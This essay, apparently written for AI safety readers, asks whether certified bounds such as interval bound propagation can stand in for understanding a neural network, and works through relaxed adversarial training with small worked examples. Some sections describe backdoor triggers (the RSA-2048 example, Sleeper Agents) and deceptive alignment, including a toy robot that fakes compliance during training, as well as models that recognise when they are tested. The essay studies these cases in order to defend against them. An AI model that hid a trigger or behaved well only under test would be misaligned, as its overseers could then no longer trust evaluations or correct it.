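# Certified bounds and interval propagation as relaxed adversaries: can they replace understanding a neural network?

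## Why searching for bad inputs is not enough

A certified bound is a proven limit on a neural network's output for every input in a stated region. The region might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, including images that have never been run through the network. Much of the work on these bounds concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted label. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest method in common use, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, from the input to the output, and ignores how the neurons depend on one another.

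AI safety researchers turned to bounds because they want confidence that a capable model will never do something catastrophic, although nobody can list the situations it will meet. Understanding the model's internal workings would be one way to get that confidence. A bound might substitute for that understanding because it acts as a relaxed adversary, an unusually strong opponent that can also choose conditions no real input could produce. If this adversary cannot make the model fail, no real input can.

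### Networks, attacks and proofs

A layered network turns an input into an output through a series of simple steps. Write $h_0$ for the input, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. Layer $k$ then computes

$$h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k),$$

where $W_k$ is a table of weights, $b_k$ is a list of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in the intermediate lists $h_k$ are the network's activations. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets, together called $\theta$, to make a loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the output gets worse.

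Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a set of examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst input that an opponent may choose near each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x') \right].$$

Here $S(x)$ is the attack set, which contains every input the adversary may choose. It might hold all slightly altered copies of an image, or every possible prompt for a language model. In practice, the procedure alternates between two steps. The adversary searches for an input with a high loss while the weights are fixed, and then training changes the weights to lower the loss on that input. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) proposed the same loop for safety, generating examples that make the model fail and then training on them.

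The difficulty lies in the inner maximum. A search usually follows the slope of the loss and stops at some input, whose loss can be no higher than the true maximum. It therefore gives a limit from below. A certificate, meaning a checkable proof that the network behaves as specified on the whole region, needs a limit from above:

$$L(\text{input found}) \;\le\; \text{true maximum} \;\le\; \text{sound bound}.$$

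If the certified upper bound is low enough, no bad input exists. A failed search can't rule one out, because the true maximum could be higher than any value the search found.

A very small network shows how wide that gap can be. Suppose an input $x$ has 64 values, each −1 or +1, and $s$ is a fixed pattern of the same kind. A single neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s \cdot x - 63)$. The product $s \cdot x$ is 64 when the input matches the pattern and at most 62 otherwise, so the neuron outputs 1 on one input and 0 on all the rest. If later layers turn that 1 into a harmful output, the network fails on only one of about 18 quintillion inputs. At a billion tries per second, testing them all would take nearly 600 years. Following the gradient does not help either, because the neuron's output is flat almost everywhere. But the neuron's weights are $s$, so anyone who reads them can identify the harmful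 input immediately.

### Acceptable behaviour and the worst case

Whether one bad input in 18 quintillion matters depends on what the model could do with it. Ziegler and colleagues separate low-stakes work, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes work, where a single failure may be catastrophic. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants worst-case assurance because a powerful system that fails catastrophically could do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain it. To illustrate the limits of testing, he supposes that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. Testing a million times longer then finds only about twenty more failures, while others will keep turning up in the world outside, which is far more complex than any training procedure.

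Checking every possible input would work in principle. The study notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a proof by Christiano that the high-stakes problem can be solved in exponential time by running the model on every possible state of its environment before each episode and training it on every catastrophe. There are far too many states for this to be practical, even for a model that only plays chess.

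Christiano asks only for acceptable behaviour, a weaker standard than flawless behaviour. The standard has two conditions, which Evan Hubinger adopted in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). First, a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average should be good enough for its developers. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard training problem much harder. A model may make an honest mistake or do nothing of interest under this standard, but deceiving its overseers might count as unacceptable.

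Developers could simply add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss. Hubinger objects that this gives only an average-case guarantee, and one that lapses when deployment differs from training. Even without any such difference the guarantee is weaker than it looks. In his simple model of the problem, the system behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability $p$ at every step, independently of the other steps, and every value of $p$ is equally likely at the outset. After $T$ training steps without incident, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in $D$ deployment steps works out as

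$$1 - \int_0^1 p^D (T+1)\,p^T \, dp = \frac{D}{T+D+1}.$$

If deployment has as many steps as training, the risk is about one half. It becomes small only if deployment is much shorter than training, which developers seldom intend. The assumption of independent, identical steps fails for a model whose behaviour depends on whether it is still in training.

### A trigger that nobody can construct

Reading the weights was enough to find the trigger of the 64-input network, but it would not be enough in Christiano's best-known example. There, a model behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published these factors. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but constructing an input that passes the check requires factoring the number. An adversary could therefore read every weight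 and understand the model completely, and still have no bad input to train on. If someone publishes the factors one day, they will appear in ordinary text, and the model will misbehave.

The trick works with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger points out that a model trained on web text might use the date, which correlates closely with whether training is over. *Low vs high stakes alignment* gives the example of a blockchain of a certain length, which will exist by 2030 but which nobody could feasibly synthesise earlier. Conditions that may have no solution are even harder to handle. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so an adversary can at least prove that a bad input exists. If the trigger were a counterexample to an unproven conjecture, the adversary could not prove even that, and a verifier would have to prove the conjecture to clear the model.

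*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes one way training could produce such a model, called deceptive alignment. The model has acquired its own objective and has learned that training will alter it if it scores badly. Scoring well is then the best way to protect the objective until training ends. In the paper's toy example, a robot runs five episodes on a three-by-three grid. The developers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. They update its parameters only after each of the first two episodes. If the robot goes to B immediately, the update replaces its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the other three.

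The example makes two substantial assumptions, that the robot knows the schedule and that it cares about later episodes. Adversarial training might also prevent a wrong objective from forming, by training the model on situations where that objective and the intended one require different actions. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to get exponentially harder as the intended objective grows more complex, because each extra bit in its description roughly doubles the number of shorter alternative objectives to rule out. They call the task very difficult, though not impossible, for a complicated objective.

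Current models show a milder form of the problem, since they can often tell a test from real use. According to Anthropic's technical report, as covered by Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested and had far greater situational awareness than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues suggest that evaluators measure this awareness separately (The Decoder, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). It can spoil a test in two ways, according to the think tank IAPS in *Evaluation Awareness*. A model may hide a dangerous ability, or it may appear more honest and cooperative than it would be in deployment.

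It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* includes results in which a model mentioned less often that it was being tested and, in some conditions, misbehaved more. One would expect this if the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, but the speaker leaves the cause open. A draft report, *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), says that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted and deleted sentences about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found limited effects on behaviour. The results may be compatible, since a model may still recognise a test after the sentence saying so is deleted.

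There is also evidence that adversarial training can make hidden behaviour harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave language models backdoors, which are harmful behaviours tied to a trigger. They then elicited unsafe behaviour and trained the models against it. The backdoors survived, and the training could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour. Because the researchers planted these backdoors, the result is evidence about whether training removes such behaviour, but not about how often it arises on its own.

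### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano's answer to the RSA-2048 model is to make the adversary's job easier by letting it propose a pseudo-input, such as the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of an actual input. Training penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description, without anyone having to factor the number.

He sets two conditions on the choice of pseudo-inputs, which Hubinger quotes. First, it must still be "easy enough" for a model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input. Second, if the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

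These conditions conflict. If the attack set contains only real inputs, the test is fair to the model, but the adversary cannot produce an input that requires factoring RSA-2048. If the set allows any description at all, the adversary can propose a distribution over inputs that would make the model try to kill everyone, and no model could pass, however good. Christiano therefore restricts the form of the descriptions, allowing "an input that contains X" but not a description that simply stipulates the bad outcome.

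In place of a strict rule about form, Hubinger proposes to weigh each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up. Treat a pseudo-input $\alpha$ as a test that any input $x$ passes or fails, and write $B(x)$ for the statement that the model behaves unacceptably on $x$. With $x$ drawn from the inputs the model will meet in deployment, his approximation is

$$P(B(x)) \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P(B(x) \mid \alpha(x)).$$

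The model's penalty is the probability that a deployment input fits the description, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that an input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the model is certain to misbehave when one does. The penalty is then 0.01. Inputs are very unlikely to fit a far-fetched description, so it adds little to the penalty of a good model.

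The product is the probability that $\alpha(x)$ and $B(x)$ both hold, which cannot exceed the probability of $B(x)$. So even with perfect estimates, the formula gives only a lower bound, as a search does. A model with a thousand unrelated triggers, each with its own description, is penalised only for the most likely one. Allowing the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably" would fix this, because it covers every trigger at once. But as Hubinger puts it, "the work still has to happen somewhere", and all the difficulty would then lie in estimating that description's probability.

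In Hubinger's scheme, an amplified version of the model does that job, for instance a person who can consult the model while answering. This overseer cannot sample inputs that contain the factors, so it has to predict the model's behaviour on them from other evidence, chiefly the model's internals. Hubinger therefore treats transparency, the ability to see what a model is computing, as the core problem.

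A pseudo-input can be a pattern of activations as well as a description in words. The adversary sets an intermediate layer's activations to the values they would take if the factor check had succeeded, and observes what the later layers do. Latent adversarial training looks for such patterns by gradient search. An interval bound covers every pattern within its limits at once, and Christiano has interpreted verification in general as an attack on an enlarged set of pseudo-inputs. Such a bound could flag the RSA-2048 model without the factors. It could also flag a harmless model whose trigger is a contradiction that no input can satisfy, because the bound does not account for which activations can occur together.

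These loose bounds make Christiano's first condition hard to meet, while searches don't meet his second. We don't yet know whether some attack set between the two is large enough for a computer to cover with a proof and small enough for a useful model to withstand. We also don't know whether a model that withstood it would be safe to trust without anyone understanding how it works.

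## How an interval bound acts as an adversary

An interval bound and a worst-case attack are both solutions to maximisation problems, which differ only in what the adversary may choose. A network with a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 is enough to show this. Its hidden layer has two neurons, $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and its output is $y = p + q$. If $x$ is positive, $p$ equals $x$ and $q$ is zero, and if $x$ is negative, $p$ is zero and $q$ equals $-x$. The output is therefore $|x|$, which never exceeds 1.

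Suppose the specification, the formal statement of which outputs are acceptable, requires $y$ to stay below 1.2, and the network meets it by a clear margin. Only some methods can prove this, depending on how much freedom they give the adversary.

### The exact problem

Specifications for neural networks often take the form of a weighted sum of outputs that must not rise above zero. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use this form for image classifiers, where the sum is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. With weights $c$ and an offset $d$, the exact adversary solves

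$$\max_{h_0,\dots,h_K} \; c \cdot h_K + d \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_0 \in S(x), \quad h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k) \;\text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

The adversary can freely choose only the input $h_0$. The values in every later layer are also variables in the problem, but the equalities determine them from the values in the layer before. (The last layer usually omits the nonlinear function $\sigma$.) If the maximum is below zero, the specification holds on the whole region.

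The equalities also make the problem hard. A ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on, and an exact solver has to consider both possibilities for every neuron whose state is uncertain. Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, encode this choice by giving each hidden neuron a variable that equals 0 or 1. The example has two such variables, which gives four combinations. With $p$ on and $q$ off, $x$ cannot be negative and $y = x$. With $q$ on and $p$ off, $y = -x$. The other two combinations force $x$ to be zero. The largest output in any of the four cases is 1, which proves the specification.

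A complete verifier, a program that always finds a proof or a real counterexample given enough time, does essentially this. With $n$ uncertain neurons, it may have to check $2^n$ cases. The problem is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers, as noted in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on one example for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

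### Replacing equalities with intervals

A relaxation replaces each equality with a weaker condition. Every real attack still satisfies the weaker condition, so the adversary loses no options and may gain some. The relaxed adversary's maximum is therefore at least as high as the true worst case, which is why it is a sound bound.

IBP retains only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Suppose the values that enter a layer lie between the lists $l$ and $u$. Their centres are $m = (l+u)/2$ and their radii are $r = (u-l)/2$. The layer multiplies by $W$ and adds $b$, which gives

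$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. A negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval but does not make it narrower, so the radius depends only on the size of the weight. The new limits are $l' = m' - r'$ and $u' = m' + r'$. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it acts on the two limits separately:

$$[\,l',\; u'\,] \;\longrightarrow\; [\,\max(0, l'),\; \max(0, u')\,].$$

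In the example, $x$ has centre 0 and radius 1. The two hidden neurons have weights 1 and −1, so the input to each lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, $p$ and $q$ each lie between 0 and 1, an interval with centre ½ and radius ½. Adding the two intervals gives the output an interval from 0 to 2, with centre 1 and radius 1.

IBP therefore gives $y$ an upper bound of 2, twice the true maximum. An output of 2 requires $p = q = 1$. But $p$ is 1 only when $x = 1$, and $q$ is 1 only when $x = -1$, so the pair is a pseudo-input that no real input produces.

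The bound can be exact, as it is for the 64-input neuron from the previous section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s \cdot x - 63)$, which outputs 1 on a single input out of 18 quintillion. The centre is −63 and the radius is 64, so the interval runs from −127 to 1 before the ReLU and from 0 to 1 after it. A few sums give the maximum output, which a search might need centuries to find. If the offset were −65 instead, the upper limit would be −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it, which would prove that the neuron never fires.

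### A fresh input for every use

IBP is exact for the 64-input neuron because the neuron uses each input only once. In the $|x|$ network, two neurons use the same input, and the adversary gives each of them a different value for it. In general, IBP computes the exact bounds for an adversary who may choose the inputs afresh for every use of every neuron.

We can see why by redrawing the network as a tree. Each neuron gets its own copy of every neuron that feeds into it, and of everything feeding into those, down to the input values. An ordinary attack would have to give all copies of an input the same value, but the interval bound's adversary may set each copy separately, anywhere within the input's allowed interval.

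Now go through the tree one layer at a time. At the bottom, each copy of an input can take any value in its interval, regardless of the others. Assume that the same is true of the copies in some later layer, so that each value $h_j$ can range freely between $l_j$ and $u_j$. A neuron in the next layer first computes $\sum_j w_j h_j + b$. Nothing ties the $h_j$ together, so the adversary gets the largest sum by choosing $u_j$ wherever the weight $w_j$ is positive and $l_j$ wherever it is negative:

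$$\max \Big( \sum_j w_j h_j + b \Big) = \sum_j w_j m_j + b + \sum_j |w_j|\, r_j.$$

The right-hand side is IBP's centre plus its radius. Since the ReLU preserves order, the neuron's largest output is the ReLU of this largest sum. The same argument gives the smallest output, and the adversary can reach every value in between because the network is continuous, so the neuron can take exactly the values in its IBP interval. Copies of the neuron depend on different inputs, so the adversary can again set them independently, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

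Gowal and colleagues define interval bound propagation (IBP) as minimising and maximising each neuron separately over the box of values that the previous layer might take. The values used for one neuron need not match those used for another, so IBP in effect treats the network as a tree in which every neuron has its own copy of the previous layer. In a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the fifth layer depends on $100^5$, or ten billion, separately chosen input values. IBP doesn't have to build this tree, because all copies of a neuron have the same interval. Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

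The tree also suggests that removing one of the adversary's fresh choices would tighten the bound with little extra computation. Suppose a classifier's last hidden value $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the right label scores $3h$, and a wrong label scores $2h$, so the wrong label never scores higher. Separate intervals still put the right score as low as 0 and the wrong one as high as 2, as if each score came from a different image. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the specification before they apply the intervals. The difference between the scores is then $2h - 3h = -h$, which is at most zero, so the bound proves that the wrong label cannot win.

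### Linear relaxation

Merging helps only at the last layer. Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence between neurons throughout the network, by recording how each hidden value is tied to its own input. Take a ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, and output $h$. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the ReLU is in a known state and needs no relaxation. If zero lies between them, Kolter and Wong replace the ReLU's bent line by the triangle that just contains it:

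$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

For the two hidden neurons of the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper sides of the triangles are $p \le (1 + x)/2$ and $q \le (1 - x)/2$. Adding them gives

$$y = p + q \;\le\; \frac{1 + x}{2} + \frac{1 - x}{2} = 1.$$

The two occurrences of $x$ cancel, so the bound equals the true maximum. IBP prevents this cancellation by replacing $x$ with its limits in each neuron before computing the sum.

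The adversary in this problem is still a relaxed one. It may pick $x = 0$ with $p = q = ½$, for an output of 1, although the real network outputs 0 there. Kolter and Wong remark that such points "may not correspond to any actual input fed through the network". They do no harm to the bound on $y$, because a real input reaches the same value. A further layer can make them matter. Let the network compute

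$$t = p + q - |p - q|,$$

using two more ReLUs for the absolute value. This is twice the smaller of $p$ and $q$, so it would be positive only if $x$ were positive and negative at once. The true maximum of $t$ is 0. Linear relaxation gives 1, by way of $p = q = ½$, and IBP gives 2. If some harmful behaviour depended on $t$ exceeding ½, the network would be perfectly safe and neither method could certify it.

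*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes this as the general weakness of relaxed verifiers, which may fail to certify a robust network. The tightest relaxation would be no easier to solve than the exact problem. It would add every average of the real activation patterns to the set of those patterns, and a linear function has the same maximum over the enlarged set as over the original, so solving the relaxed problem would also solve the exact one. This is why most methods relax smaller pieces, such as one neuron at a time.

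A full linear relaxation that starts from IBP's intervals is never looser than IBP, because each triangle fits inside the rectangle that the intervals allow. Faster versions can be looser than IBP. They keep one straight line below each ReLU and one above it, and substitute these lines backwards through the network instead of solving the whole linear problem. The lower bound $h \ge \alpha z$ is valid for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. To save time, Kolter and Wong fix $\alpha$ at $u/(u - l)$, which is ½ in the example. The lower limit on $p$ is then −½, whereas IBP gives the correct value of 0. Salman and colleagues explain that later methods, including CROWN and DeepPoly, verify more because they let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one.

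*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) relaxes the network's slopes instead of its activations. It uses the fact that an output can't rise by more than the size of the perturbation times the steepest slope in the region. For a network with one hidden layer, the paper lets the adversary choose each neuron's slope between 0 and 1, without regard to the input. In the $|x|$ network, the output is 0 at $x = 0$, and the overall slope is the slope of $p$'s ReLU minus that of $q$'s. The overall slope can't be steeper than 1 in either direction, so after a change of at most 1 in $x$ the output is at most 1, which is again the correct answer. For larger networks, choosing the slopes becomes a problem similar to MAXCUT, an NP-hard graph problem, and the paper relaxes it again.

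### What each method reports about "y below 1.2"

If an adversary chooses $x$ and can also shift $p$ and $q$ by up to 0.25 each, as in an attack on activations, its best choice is $x = 1$ with both shifts upwards. This gives $p = 1.25$, $q = 0.25$ and an output of 1.5.

A complete verifier finds the true maximum of 1 and certifies the specification, and so does linear relaxation. A gradient search over real inputs climbs to $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and finds no violation, but this does not prove that none exists. The adversary that perturbs activations reports a failure because it reaches 1.5, which is above the limit, although no real input causes a failure. If its shifts are limited to 0.05, the largest output is 1.1 and the attack fails. IBP gives a bound of 2 and issues no certificate, which means the proof did not succeed but is not evidence that the network is faulty.

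Developers who want an IBP certificate can change the network without changing what it computes. Let the output be

$$y' = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q).$$

For every allowed $x$ this still equals $|x|$, but the extra ReLU caps the output at 1 for any $p$ and $q$. In IBP, the sum $p + q$ lies between 0 and 2, so the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1 and its output between 0 and 1. This puts $y'$ between 0 and 1, so IBP can now prove the specification.

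So an interval bound depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained against the IBP bound can adapt until it becomes much tighter. Each training step also takes little compute, which leaves room for larger models and more tuning. Together, these make IBP useful for training even though it is a loose method. The capped network also shows what it would mean for a bound to replace understanding, because someone can check the proof without knowing what $p$ and $q$ stand for, or that they can never both be 1. But whoever added the cap knew in advance which output to limit and by how much.

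### Larger attack sets and shorter proofs

Christiano described this trade in general terms in 2018, using the mathematical idea of duality. A maximisation problem, the primal, has a companion minimisation problem, the dual, and any candidate solution of the dual sets an upper limit on the primal. In adversarial training, the primal is the search for an input on which the system behaves badly. The dual is an explicit list of all inputs, showing that the system does well on each. The list would have 18 quintillion entries for the 64-input neuron. Christiano sees a connection between the exponential length of the list and the exponential difficulty of the adversary's search.

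In his account, verification makes both tasks easier by allowing more attacks. The adversary can search more easily because it has more ways to succeed, and the certificate can be much shorter because it no longer has to separate real inputs from everything else. What counts as an attack depends on the kind of proof. For proofs in first-order logic, the adversary needs only some mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. For sum-of-squares proofs, which work with polynomials, it needs a pseudodistribution, an assignment of numbers that passes certain consistency checks for a probability distribution but need not be one. For some linear programming proofs, it attacks an extrapolation of the model.

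The $|x|$ network illustrates the last case. Its linear certificate consists of the two upper lines and a weight of 1 for each when adding them. Anyone can check it by confirming that each line lies above its ReLU and that the sum is 1. An IBP certificate is equally simple, since it lists two numbers per neuron and the checker repeats the arithmetic.

Certificates can range from one interval proof to a list of all inputs. For example, we can split the region at zero and run IBP on each half. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the interval for $p$ shrinks to exactly 0, while $q$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 1. The other half gives the same limit with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Together, these two short proofs certify "y below 1.2" for the original network, which one proof for the whole region failed to do. Each split restricts the adversary, who can no longer combine an input from one half with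 an input from the other, but also makes the certificate longer. If we keep splitting until each piece is a single input, the certificate becomes Christiano's list. Complete verifiers work somewhere in this range, and Salman and colleagues note that many of them use a relaxation as a subroutine to speed up the exact search.

The dual also has a practical advantage. A dual solution gives a valid bound at any stage of the computation, whereas a search for attacks that stops halfway shows nothing about the inputs it didn't try. The method in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) therefore lets the user stop at any time and keep the bound reached so far. Kolter and Wong show that the dual of their linear problem can itself be written as a network, much like the one that computes gradients during training. The fast linear methods compute only one dual candidate, in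 a single backward pass. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes that candidate as suboptimal, so the bound is valid but looser than it could be.

Working with the dual does not remove the looseness of the relaxation. Salman and colleagues prove, for ReLU and several other common nonlinear functions, that the standard dual of the exact problem, taken before any equalities are relaxed, gives the same bound as the best relaxation that treats each nonlinear layer separately.

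Christiano's proposal is also broader than certificates for a written specification, since nobody can write "does not deceive its overseers" as a weighted sum of outputs. He suggests starting from some external check for catastrophe, extending it to the enlarged set of attacks, and training an adversary against the extended check. The result would have a statistical meaning and would no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense. He also warns that the adversary's power over internal computation needs constraints, because an adversary with too much power can trivially cause a catastrophe in any model.

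### Searching and bounding

The methods differ in two separate ways: which attacks the adversary may use, and whether the method searches for the largest value or computes an upper bound on it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) relaxes the attack set, as IBP does, but it uses a gradient search over activations and so cannot prove anything. The table classifies four methods by these two differences and lists the values they give for the $|x|$ network.

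| | Search for the maximum | Bound the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| **Real inputs** | Adversarial training: finds an output of 1 | Complete verification: proves that the maximum is 1 |
| **Relaxed attack set** | LAT, with shifts of 0.25: finds an output of 1.5 | IBP: proves that the maximum is at most 2 |

Only the right-hand column gives a guarantee, because a search can miss the worst case. Gowal and colleagues show this with a small image classifier and a handwritten "eight". Their gradient attack used 200 steps and ten random restarts, and could change each pixel by up to 0.1. The network still classified the worst image it found as an "eight", but an exhaustive search found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a "two".

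Searching a relaxed attack set does not fix this. The relaxed maximum is at least as high as the real one, but the search may stop well short of it and return a value above or below the real maximum. An attack set built around a single training example may also leave out some of the real activation patterns. Suppose LAT holds the input at a training example, $x = 0.2$, and perturbs only the activations. Shifts of 0.25 can raise the output to 0.7 at most, while the real input $x = 1$ gives 1, so even a perfect search of this set would not bound the output over the whole region.

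Whether training minimises a lower or an upper bound on the worst-case loss also affects the network it produces. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises a lower bound. Where the search for adversarial inputs badly underestimates the worst-case loss, the network looks better than it is, and training may favour those weights. A loose upper bound makes a network look worse than it is, so training tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose. Minimising an upper bound is therefore safer, though it may reject good networks.

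### Is IBP a limiting case of latent attacks?

LAT and IBP share a row of the table, and in one respect IBP is roughly the limiting case of latent attacks, where the adversary is as strong as possible. Among adversaries that must keep each neuron within some range, the IBP adversary ignores all dependence between neurons, so no constraint from that dependence is left to relax.

The IBP adversary is still weaker than one who could choose the output directly and so violate any specification that forbids some output. IBP is useful because it limits the adversary to a range for each neuron, derived from the input region and the weights. These ranges shrink when the region shrinks. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1, IBP gives $q = 0$ and an output between 0.5 and 1, which is exactly the true range. In LAT, by contrast, someone sets the size of the perturbation by hand, and an allowance of 0.25 per neuron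 still gives a maximum of 1.5 on the smaller region.

A latent attack also does not turn into IBP as its perturbations grow. On the full region, IBP's box of hidden values contains every pair with $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1. An adversary with shifts of 0.25 can reach $p = 1.25$ and $q = 0.25$, which is outside the box, but cannot reach $p = q = 1$, which is inside it. Reaching that corner takes shifts of 1, because one of the two neurons is always zero for a real input. With shifts that large, the adversary can also push the output to 3, above IBP's limit of 2. So a network may pass either test, the latent attack or the interval certificate, and fail the other.

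A box of activations also differs from a description of a situation, which is the kind of pseudo-input Hubinger weighs in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A description picks out a possibly empty set of real inputs, and an overseer can ask how likely a deployment input is to fit it. No input fits the description "$p$ and $q$ both equal 1", so its probability is zero. Under Hubinger's formula it therefore adds nothing to the model's penalty, however bad the resulting output would be, whereas IBP gives the same pattern full weight.

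Hubinger assumes that a condition the model cannot test won't affect its probability of misbehaving. If so, any description that matters corresponds to some difference in the activations, and sound intervals over all the relevant inputs contain those activations without anyone having to find them. But the intervals also contain every other combination of values within the same limits. To tell the combinations that fit the description from those that fit nothing, someone would need to know what the activations represent.

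## What theorems say about loose bounds

Interval bounds are loose because they cover combinations of activations that no real input produces. Theorems about how much of this looseness is unavoidable seem at first to conflict. No fast method can give tight bounds for every network, and for some very simple functions, interval bounds are loose in every network that computes them. Yet every continuous function has a network whose interval bounds are as tight as one likes.

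### Why exact verification is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for linear specifications on a bounded input region. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues point out in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) that the theorem strictly concerns the search for an input that breaks the specification. Running the network on a proposed input shows whether it breaks the specification, but finding such an input is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, including satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.

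A small network shows the connection. It simplifies a construction that Wang and colleagues use for a wider class of activation functions. Take a formula made of $k$ clauses such as "A or not B or C", all of which must hold. Give the network one input $x$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let $z$ be $x$ where the variable appears plainly and $1 - x$ where it appears with a "not". The network computes

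$$a = \min(1, \mathrm{ReLU}(10z - 6)), \qquad c = \min(1,\, a_1 + a_2 + a_3), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 + \dots + c_k - (k-1)),$$

with one $a$ for each term and one $c$ for each clause. A ReLU can compute the minimum, because $\min(1, s) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$ .

If some assignment satisfies the formula, entering it as zeros and ones gives every clause the value 1, and the output is 1. If none does, the output is 0 on every input. Rounding each $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 shows why. Every term with a positive $a$ had $z$ above 0.6, so it is true after rounding. Since no assignment satisfies the formula, the rounded one leaves at least one clause without a true term. That clause had no term with a positive $a$, so its value is 0, the sum is at most $k - 1$, and the last ReLU outputs 0.

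The network's maximum is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. Any method that computed the maximum with an error below ½ would solve the satisfiability problem, and every known method for that takes exponential time in the worst case. IBP gives an upper bound of 1 even for unsatisfiable formulas, because it bounds each clause separately and each clause's interval reaches 1.

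Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with outputs between 0 and 1. Estimating both ends of the output range to within any error smaller than ½ is NP-hard, while an error of ½ is trivial to achieve by always answering ½. Accepting a slightly loose bound therefore doesn't make the worst case easier.

These results assume that P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, and they concern networks built to be difficult. Real networks may be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on the networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it handled networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could analyse.

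### How the gap grows with depth

Hardness explains why a fast bound must sometimes be loose, but not why IBP gets so much worse in deep networks. That comes from its arithmetic, which multiplies the radii by $|W|$ at each layer. Consider the matrix

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The linear layer that maps $(x, y)$ to $\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt 2}, \frac{x-y}{\sqrt 2}\right)$ reflects the plane across a line, so applying it twice returns the original input. If both inputs lie within $r$ of zero, they still do after two layers. But interval bound propagation (IBP) multiplies the radius by $\sqrt 2$ at each layer, so two layers double it and twenty multiply it by 1,024. The first layer's bounds are tight for each output separately, since each can reach $\sqrt 2\, r$. But when one output is at its extreme, the other must be zero, and IBP discards this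 constraint before the second layer.

Wide layers lose much more. Let each layer be a random rotation of $n$ numbers. The absolute weights into a neuron then add up to about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, which is 8 for a width of 100 and 51 for a width of 4,096. Several random rotations in a row amount to a single random rotation, so after $L$ layers, starting from inputs with radius 1,

$$\text{true radius} \approx \sqrt{2n/\pi}, \qquad \text{IBP radius} \approx \left(\sqrt{2n/\pi}\right)^{L}.$$

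With 4,096 neurons per layer, each output stays within about 51 of its centre at any depth, but interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a radius of about $10^{17}$ after ten layers.

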